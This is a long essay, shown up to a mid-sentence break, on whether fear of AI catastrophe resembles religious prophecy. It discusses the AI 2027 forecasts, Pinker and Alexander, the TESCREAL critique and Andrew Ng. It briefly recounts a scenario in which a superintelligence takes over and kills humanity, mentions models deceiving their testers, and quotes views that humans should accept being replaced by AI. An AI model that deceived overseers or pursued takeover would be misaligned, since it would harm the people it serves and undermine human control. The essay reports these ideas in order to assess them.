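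Judged by past forecasts, predictions about the climate deserve more trust than predictions about AI. Climate scientists have been making testable projections since the 1970s, and most have held up fairly well. AI researchers have a long record of promising too much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that most people in the field were disappointed with its progress over the previous twenty-five years. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project with much publicity in the early 1980s and ended it quietly in 1992. But the failures in AI were mostly failures to build intelligent machines on time. They are a reason to doubt anyone's predicted dates, but they are little evidence about whether such machines would be safe.

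#### Warnings from scientists

In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) discusses people who fear the end of the world because of the best science of their day. His oldest example is Seneca, whose Stoic astronomy implied that worlds regularly end in catastrophe. After Newton published his *Principia*, astronomers worried that the solar system might be unstable and that planets might collide. Many people in nuclear research later feared nuclear war. Schliesser agrees that Christian ideas resurface in today's movements, but he uses the Stoics to argue that scientific apocalypticism doesn't depend on Christianity. This argument counts against Geraci's view that the hopes of AI enthusiasts come from Jewish and Christian belief.

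The astronomers' fear led to much useful mathematics and physics, and the work eventually suggested that the solar system was more stable than people had thought. Schliesser doubts that the fears about climate and AI can be resolved this way. In both cases, he writes, "no likely discoverable set of facts could dissipate the dread." With AI, his reason is that machines may soon build their own successors, and humans could not follow the steps in time to catch a threat.

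This seems too pessimistic. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or if companies used very capable systems for a decade without serious trouble, many worried people would probably relax. But Schliesser is right that such evidence might arrive too late to help. He also admits that he is generalising from only a few cases.

People often give special weight to warnings from scientists who helped build the technology. After a young researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that most people assumed the technology's makers must know best. It argues that AI companies have encouraged the public to see their staff as geniuses, so that even a warning becomes a kind of advertisement.

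This is partly true, because a person can know how to train a model without knowing how governments would react to a dangerous one. People also like to believe that their own work is important. Still, the physicists of the 1940s knew better than anyone whether an atomic bomb would work. Scientists who warn about their own field deserve more attention than a sect does, particularly when they predict what the technology will be able to do.

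The warning about AI partly fits each of the three classes. It has a few social features of a sect, its subject is a new technology, and some of its best-known supporters built that technology. No statistical rule determines which class is correct, and a critic who considers only the sects has assumed most of the conclusion.

### What believers do when a date passes

Critics who expect believers to explain away failed predictions usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the social psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The group expected flying saucers to rescue the faithful, but neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, Martin's followers then became more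 committed and began looking for converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. On his account, someone who has given up a job for a belief finds it painful to admit the belief was false, and can keep believing more easily if other people join.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in an article based on newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date of the flood, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered, for instance by faking psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the sect most famous for becoming more committed after a failed prophecy did not do so. Some groups do survive failed prophecies, but critics need to look at what people who worry about AI have done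 rather than assume they will behave as Festinger described.

Around 2001, the institute Yudkowsky had founded, which then hoped to build a superintelligence itself, guessed that its AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such an AI. Critics can fairly point out that Yudkowsky still believed superintelligence would decide humanity's future. But he came to think that the machine he had wanted to build would probably kill everyone, which is a change at least as important as the belief he kept.

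It also matters whether a date was a predicted time of disaster or a deadline for action. The Hinternet, in an essay comparing fears about climate, AI and war, recalls a 2018 retweet by the climate activist Greta Thunberg that many right-wing readers took to mean that people had until 2023 to solve the problem. When 2023 came, Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that everyone was still here. But on that reading 2023 was a deadline for action, and a climate scientist could think that people had missed it without expecting anyone to die that year. However, it is hard to say what would show that such a deadline was wrong.

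#### How AI 2027 has done so far

The AI Futures Project offers the best test of how people who warn about AI treat their mistakes. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got most of it right. He predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy two or three years later than it did, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The assessment is by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo, so it is a friendly one.

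In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and a superintelligence follows by early 2028. In one ending, the superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had accepted a trade-off, since a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people something specific to check.

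In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions themselves. For each measurable prediction about 2025, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A score of 100 per cent meant that progress was on schedule, and 50 per cent meant that it was half as fast. The first version put the overall pace at about 65 per cent.

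| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, at its 2025 rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

An error in a graph they had published complicated the grading. The graph projected how quickly the length of programming tasks that AI can handle would grow. Actual progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace implied by a central run of their model. They reported both figures.

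They also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. They wrote before the testing organisation METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without. After that trial they lowered their estimate for early 2025. By the revised estimate, the world had only reached about the level where their story began by the end of the year.

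To their credit, they averaged the scores by category, although averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given a more flattering 75 per cent. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and they thought individual averaging gave it too much weight. They graded the scenario's descriptive passages more generously. They judged most of them "on pace", though they admitted that one had been easy to get right because it was already true when they wrote it. An outside grader might have been stricter.

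Sceptics have sometimes exaggerated how badly such forecasts have done. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". A forecast whose events unfold at two-thirds of the predicted speed gets its dates wrong, but it is much closer than Ehrlich's. AI enthusiasts also get dates wrong. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false.

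By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved its dates back. The new forecast was the early 2030s for AI that could improve itself and 2034 for superintelligence, according to Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose Hungarian title means "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed".

In November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, they concluded that, if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Thezvi thinks the chance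 of this is somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

People joked about a postponed apocalypse when forecasters moved their dates later. After the dates moved earlier, Wennerberg (2026) began *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* by announcing that the prophets of doom had updated their timelines. Forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence, so it is unfair to treat every change as a sign of religion. Forecasters who publish a spreadsheet of their errors are also doing something that sects typically do not.

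But the grading covers only things like test scores and revenue, and a group could predict those very well and still be wrong about extinction. It doesn't test the claim that a superintelligence would turn on people, the part of *AI 2027* that critics find most like a prophecy. The group has also kept its central fear while its dates moved in both directions, so critics may reasonably ask what would make it give up that fear. Several uneventful years after the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027 ought to count heavily against the scenario.

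### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker quarrelled in public about whose predictions had failed. Pinker had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which also argued that a constant "drumbeat of doom" does psychological harm. zachfreitasgroff (2018) replied in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that many mistaken predictions in the past were no reason to dismiss every such worry. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted a different complaint from Pinker, that believers begin with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding "one dubious assumption after another". This complaint is about the argument itself and would apply even if nobody had ever predicted the end of the world before.

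On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He praised Alexander's integrity but continued to call most doomer scenarios preposterous, beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also objected that such scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment.

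Alexander answered that his case did not depend on anything so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will probably be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "larger" is ambiguous, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person in every sense that matters.

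He then listed occasions on which Pinker had, in his view, wrongly doubted that AI would improve:

- In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker thought it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent.
- In 2022, models failed sums such as adding one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do these sums.
- In 2023, Pinker noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

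The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) supports part of this in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. He recalls that in the 2022 exchanges Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker underestimated how quickly the models would improve, and he should now be less confident about their future limits. But an opponent chose these examples, and most are hard to grade because they express doubt without giving a date or a number. They also concern what AI can do, so Pinker could have been wrong about all of them and still be right that a very capable machine would not want to kill anyone.

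Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opening with Alexander's own predictions. He quoted the passage of *AI 2027* in which the machine releases its biological weapons, and noted that Alexander co-wrote the scenario and had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also pointed out that the scenario's most likely year was only about six weeks away.

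Pinker's point about the date is weaker than it looks. In the passage he quotes, the killing takes place in mid-2030, and 2027 is when AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were somewhat later. Alexander has also said that he can't take credit for the forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and 50 per cent by 2034. If AI can't do this by the end of 2027, that won't show his forecast was wrong, because he thought that outcome more likely.

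But Pinker asks a good question about the extinction figures. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about a quarter of the days for which they gave a 25 per cent chance, whereas nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way. A figure like Alexander's one in five reflects how worried he is after considering the arguments, not a measured frequency. The same is true of a sceptic's estimate of nearly zero.

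In his open letter, Pinker suggested that bets should be on verifiable predictions rather than on who persuades an audience. He and Alexander could not usefully bet on extinction, because Alexander would not be alive to collect if he won. They would have to bet on something earlier, such as whether an AI system can do the job of a researcher at an AI company by a given date.

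## The TESCREAL paper and its critics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres judge AI safety advocates by the history of their ideas rather than by their predictions. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher who writes about human extinction. Their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", appeared in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, but the idea had already spread by then. DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates the acronym to 2023. Gebru gave a talk on the idea at a machine learning conference that year, and *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cited the talk within months.

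Gebru and Torres argue that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because of seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. They say these ideologies descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also compare the ideologies to a religion, which Torres has done mostly in magazine articles and a newsletter. Either argument could be wrong without affecting the other, because the eugenics argument is about where the ideas came from and the religious one is about what they resemble.

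### The seven ideologies

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives indefinitely long lives and a sense of echolocation as examples.
- Extropianism was an early and mostly libertarian transhumanist movement, which hoped that life and intelligence could expand without limit.
- Singularitarians believe that machines will soon overtake human intelligence and that people should work to make this happen safely.
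- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, is the hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes.
- Effective altruism is the search for the most effective ways to do good.
- Longtermism gives priority to the long-term future.

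Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists their four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies have common roots and many of the same adherents. They share an eschatology, a doctrine about how history ends, in which technology brings either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find the discriminatory attitudes of early eugenics "pervasive" in the community. The same few billionaires fund much of it, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and, before his conviction for fraud, Sam Bankman-Fried.

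The overlap in people is easy to confirm, and any good history of AI safety has to include transhumanism. Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and called himself a singularitarian before he created LessWrong. Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his institute at Oxford later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### The descent from eugenics

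Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He and his followers wanted to improve what they called the human stock. "Positive" eugenics meant encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics meant preventing the supposedly unfit from having any. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and say that it had declined by the 1970s. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation, without selective breeding. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a public guide, traces the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley used it for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Huxley was a president of the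 British Eugenics Society.

The last step in the argument connects transhumanism to AGI. Transhumanists value intelligence and want more of it, and a superintelligent machine would have more than any enhanced person could. Gebru and Torres trace what they call an obsession with IQ back to the first eugenicists. They therefore see AGI as the latest attempt to create a superior being.

Today's supporters of genetic enhancement say they reject the racism of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. They quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which suggested that genes may partly explain differences in IQ scores between races. The best-known example is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He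 apologised for it in 2023. The Guardian has also reported that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" attended a conference at a venue that rationalists and effective altruists use.

The history is mostly sound, but a shared origin does not show a shared aim, and assuming that it does would be the genetic fallacy. Galton also devised the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and other eugenicists built much of modern statistics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* links to an article about eugenicists' role in statistics. Gebru's well-known research on racial bias in face recognition uses statistics, and it would be absurd to call that research eugenic because of Galton's role in the field.

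The evidence of present racism is stronger because it doesn't depend on where the movement's ideas came from. If influential people in a movement believe that some races are less intelligent, that is a reason to distrust their judgement about whose interests matter. But quotations from famous members cannot show that racism is "pervasive" among many thousands of people, though a survey of ordinary members could.

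The eugenics argument also applies much better to people who hope for AGI than to people who fear it. Someone who wants to create a superior being might resemble Galton in some ways, but people who campaign to stop companies from creating one, because it might replace the people alive today, want nearly the opposite.

### The case against AGI

Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that people can't test whether a system is safe until they know what it is for. For a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, engineers can specify the images, hospitals and kinds of patients, and then count the missed tumours in each group. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that is meant to do everything.

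Companies also disagree about what AGI is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects rival definitions, beginning with the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires machines to outperform people "at most economically valuable work". That definition sets a commercial standard and does not specify which behaviour a tester should check.

Gebru and Torres add, according to Jaiswal, that the race to build AGI uses enormous amounts of energy and data, and that the environmental damage and unsafe outputs fall hardest on marginalised groups. They also accuse companies of using talk of extinction to avoid responsibility for present harms, arguing that a company that says it is protecting humanity from AGI can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products. They conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and instead build "well-defined, well-scoped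 systems that prioritize people's safety".

This argument doesn't depend on any link to Galton. One answer is that companies can test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, without listing all its uses. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped plans to release its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing. Testing can therefore give a company a reason to hold a model back, but it can't rule out dangers nobody thought to test for. Gebru and Torres agree with many of the safety advocates they criticise on this point.

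The Economist also supports one of the TESCREAL paper's causal claims. It says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers of AI would control it, but that they probably sped up its development by creating more competitors.

### Torres on the religion of Silicon Valley

Gebru has described the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its doomers as a "secular religion selling AGI enabled utopia and apocalypse". Torres has developed this idea at greater length, drawing on personal experience. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, published in Sirius, they recall being critical of transhumanism when they first encountered it in the mid-2000s, but they later came to accept it. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* recounts that they spent roughly a decade promoting longtermism in their academic work.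 In December 2019 they announced that wide acceptance of longtermism would be a catastrophe. As a former believer, Torres knows things that an outsider would miss, but may also hold grudges.

Torres makes the comparison to religion most fully in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an essay in Truthdig. Torres begins by citing a survey in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and argues that such beliefs have affected American policy in the Middle East. Some scholars call these believers an "Armageddon Lobby". Torres thinks Silicon Valley now has a secular equivalent that may be more powerful.

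Its creed has a descriptive part and a normative part. The descriptive claim is that digital beings will replace biological ones within decades, whatever anyone wants. Torres quotes Musk's remark that humanity looks like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. In 2018, Sam Altman signed up with a company that hoped to preserve his brain, and he said he assumed it would be uploaded to the cloud.

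The normative claim is that people should welcome their replacement. Google founder Larry Page has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, an influential computer scientist, has argued that AI might displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". Podcaster Daniel Faggella wants AGI to be a "worthy successor" to which people would gladly hand over the government.

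Page and Sutton seem to hold something like a faith in progress that leads to a superhuman power, and Torres is right to find this alarming. The essay extends Geraci's comparison from Moravec and Kurzweil to much richer people.

The descriptive claim has weaker support. Torres writes that "just about everyone" in Silicon Valley believes the digital takeover is inevitable, but offers only a handful of famous men as evidence. Altman's plan for his brain shows that he expected uploading to work, but not that he expected machines to replace everyone else. Torres also cites Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. That conjecture holds only if research does not "effectively cease", so it allows that research could stop. Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence must think that stopping is possible.

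These campaigners reject the normative claim too. Yudkowsky, like Musk and Page, expects a superintelligence to replace humanity, but he has spent much of his life trying to prevent it. If "Edgelord Eschatology" describes a religion, he is better described as a dissenter from its doctrine.

### Torres on effective altruism as a cult

Torres had called longtermists an "apocalypse cult" in an earlier Truthdig article. In December 2025 they published *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*, which they describe as an in-depth examination of how the movement "instantiates a cult". Another essay, *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), followed on 18 September 2026. It opens with the conduct of the movement's leaders, whom Torres compares to televangelists. The leaders include William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

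| Torres's accusation | Evidence offered | How well it fits a cult |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders told followers to set aside their scruples for the cause. | MacAskill met Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a lucrative job, even at an immoral firm, in order to donate. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison. | Partly. Cults often put the cause above ordinary morality, but so do some political parties and businesses. |
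| Leaders misled the public about their patron. | MacAskill and others said that Bankman-Fried lived modestly. He flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. | Weakly. Charities with no other sign of a cult also flatter their donors. |
| Leaders preached modesty and lived in luxury. | MacAskill spoke of giving away half his income. A whistleblower said that his book had a promotional budget of up to $10 million, and its launch party was at a restaurant that charged $438 a head. | Weakly. This is a charge of hypocrisy, and a publicity budget is not personal income. |
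| Leaders kept members in the dark. | Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. Most members learned of it from Torres's tweet. | Best of the four, because high-control groups restrict what members know. |

Torres has good reason to be angry about some of this. Effective altruists vouched for a man who stole billions of dollars, and the movement's donors were entitled to hear about the mansion. But Lifton's criteria concern the control of members, and none of these episodes shows leaders cutting people off from their families, extracting confessions or punishing those who leave.

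Torres's essay also links to some evidence against the cult comparison: two threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's own website. One, about the mansion, is titled "Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?" The other calls for the return of a chateau in the Czech Republic that effective altruists had bought with Bankman-Fried's money. Cult members do not usually make such demands of their leaders in public, on the group's own forum.

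A smaller group within or near the movement could still be a high-control group, but a critic would have to show it for that group. (The section on the rationalist community examines several.)

Other writers have combined the cult accusation with the TESCREAL idea. Morris argues that a conspiracy of technology elites has turned effective altruism into "a far-right cult in scientific clothing". This claim goes well beyond the paper, whose argument relies mostly on public writings and known donations and does not depend on a conspiracy.

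### Does the bundle hold together?

Brennan's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the concept can help a confused outsider, who might read Yudkowsky or the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen without knowing that transhumanists had started the conversation. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to be a cyborg. Brennan also says that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context and treats them as plans.

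The TESCREAL acronym groups Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with cosmists, but he said "I've never in my life met a cosmist". The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan observed that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists who give to the poor are astonished to be accused of being part of a eugenic plot.

Popular versions of the idea can be careless about differences within the groups they describe. Global poverty is still one of effective altruism's main causes, but Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, writes that effective altruists want to spend money on rogue AI and asteroids rather than on saving the lives of poor people. Johnson also acknowledges that rationalists are on both sides of the AI debate, yet still calls them one movement awaiting a "Machine God".

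Torres replies in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the boosters and the doomers are two branches of one family. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* includes Torres's further claim that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Some of the funding for effective altruism supports this reply. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* notes that Musk and Thiel have both funded parts of the movement, and says that its adherents and the technology right "confusingly, overlap" even while they fight over AI safety.

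Yudkowsky and Andreessen are a good test because each is a leading voice on his side. Andreessen set out his views in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Techdirt treats it as the clearest statement of effective accelerationism, a movement whose followers say humanity must "accelerate or die".

| Question | Yudkowsky | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Could technology bring a far better future? | Yes, if people first learn to align a superintelligence. | Yes, and free markets will bring it. |
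| Should humanity settle space? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Will superintelligence kill everyone? | Almost certainly, if anyone builds it soon. | No. He has called this fear a cult. |
| Should companies build more powerful AI now? | No. Governments should stop them, by force if necessary. | Yes. Delay would cost lives, which he calls a form of murder. |
| Is "existential risk" a useful idea? | He has built his career on it. | He lists the phrase among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. |

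They agree on the first two questions. Andreessen quotes Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, although he also says he is not a utopian. Gebru and Torres are largely right that both men inherited transhumanist hopes.

On the other three questions they disagree sharply. That alone does not prove that they have different ideologies, since Stalin and Trotsky were both Marxists and still wanted different things in 1937. But someone who knows only that a person is a "TESCREAList" can't predict whether that person would vote to close OpenAI or to subsidise it, which is the most important question for policymakers.

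Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky does too, though for different reasons and perhaps not forever. Torres also thinks AI can cause harm. According to the biographical article *Émile P. Torres*, they once wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, but turned against it and supported ideas such as a moratorium on AI development. In *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (2026), Torres warns of a "potentially catastrophic" wave of cyberattacks.

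Many safety researchers hold none of the seven views. A computer scientist may have decided that AI is dangerous after watching models deceive their testers, without having read Bostrom. Gebru and Torres anticipate this objection, acknowledging that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to the ideologies or even knows about them, but they say the ideologies still "drive the AGI race." An ideology can shape an institution whose staff do not share it, as a church's doctrine shapes a hospital that employs atheists.

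This reply defends the paper but limits what it can show. If the claim is only about what drives the race, it doesn't explain why a particular researcher is worried or show whether the worry is justified. The claim is also stronger for the race's early years, when people with transhumanist hopes or fears helped found and fund several of the leading companies. By 2026 those companies and their investors were also chasing enormous profits, which would be reason enough to race even without the influence of cosmism.

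James Hughes, the transhumanist who warned in 2008 about millennial thinking, and Eli Sennesh are harsher critics. They call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together contradictory philosophies. Hughes himself is a counterexample to any simple version of the bundle, because he is a left-wing transhumanist, while the extropians were mostly libertarians.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong for the paper, however. A conspiracy theory needs people who secretly coordinate, and Gebru and Torres describe a set of ideas whose supporters publish books and donate under their own names. The label fits Morris better. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, makes a more moderate complaint, which seems right. He finds the idea highly polemical and says it leaves out parts of the history of AI that do not fit the story. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder",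 which does not address the omissions. People were trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, long before extropians or effective altruists existed.

### "Whose Safety?" and the evidence from research papers

Scholars now build on the paper in their own research. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety neglects racism against black people and that this neglect is no accident. They write that the safety community has "deep ties to eugenics" and "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies", and cite Gebru and Torres for the connection. They also draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were humanity itself. In their view, people who speak of saving humanity have already decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

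They quote Max Tegmark, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also examine the safety policies of AI companies. Most of these policies require the company to act if a model passes a threshold for biological weapons, but have no such threshold for racial discrimination. The exceptions are Nvidia, whose policy covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere.

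Unlike most writers on the subject, Silva and Oduro then tested their expectations, and said in advance which results would count against them. They collected 69,344 papers that ten leading conferences had accepted between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 with usable abstracts. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning.

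| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 of 2,182 |
| Safety papers that name black or African-diaspora communities | None |
| Papers that mention harms affecting society directly | 11% of safety papers, 78% of ethics papers |
| Papers focused on race that describe the harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 |

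These numbers show that published safety research contains almost nothing about race. That is a fair criticism of a field that claims to protect everybody. A model that gave black patients worse medical advice could do great harm while remaining under human control.

The definitions produce part of the result, though. Silva and Oduro told the language model to put research on discrimination under ethics, and research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk under safety. Each paper could go into only one class, so a study of racial bias would usually count as ethics even if its authors thought of it as safety work. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their main design decision and defend them as the ones institutions already use. But if institutions already divide the work this way, the small number of safety papers about race partly reflects that division.

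The counts give even less support to the eugenics explanation. Papers focused on race make up about 0.4 per cent of the whole collection, and more than half of them appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of the papers. The rest of machine learning therefore neglects race too, including thousands of papers on subjects such as faster training, whose authors have no evident connection with transhumanism. A cause peculiar to AI safety cannot explain neglect across the whole field. To support the claim about eugenics, researchers would need to show that safety groups with ties to the seven ideologies pay less attention to race than safety groups without such ties.

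## How machine learning academics took up the comparison

Machine learning researchers were slow to describe worry about AI as a religion. In the 2010s, the best-known sceptics in the field mostly argued that dangerous machines were too far off to study. A few researchers began comparing such worry to a cult in 2023, after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI and some of the field's most respected scientists warned of extinction. Others made nearly the same objections without religious language.

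### Andrew Ng, from Mars to motives

Andrew Ng made the best-known joke in the debate when he said he worried about computers turning evil no more than about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. Ng, a Stanford professor who had co-founded the research group Google Brain, was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. An interviewer had asked him for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. In the text that Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted that May, Ng replied that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, if people invented some technology that nobody had heard of yet, and asked "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" He repeated the Mars line at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he did expect robots to put people out of work.

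Ng was making a forecast and also claiming that early work on the problem would be useless. The forecast has aged badly. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, teased him about the difference a few years of research had made. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a good reply to the second claim from Stuart Russell. He points out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He says a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

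Whatever its faults, the Mars remark was about machines. Ng did not discuss what was wrong with the people who worried about them.

By 2023 several scientists Ng admired were worried about the danger from AI. In *Existential Risk*, a letter to newsletter readers, he wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he asked them to suggest people who could explain the danger to him. He reported what he had heard that October in The Batch (2023), his education company's newsletter. The people he had sought out feared that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system would drive humans to extinction by accident, as humans have done to other species. Ng found their arguments vague. He said he couldn't prove that AI would not kill everyone, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not bring hostile aliens.

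In the same letter, which The Batch also published separately as *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng complained that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. A few days later SiliconANGLE (2023) reported an interview in which he criticised what its reporter called a "doom myth" in the technology industry. His main objection was now that the worry did damage, whereas in 2015 it had been that the worry was premature.

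He turned to psychology a year later, in his letter for Halloween 2024, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He listed several incentives to spread fear:

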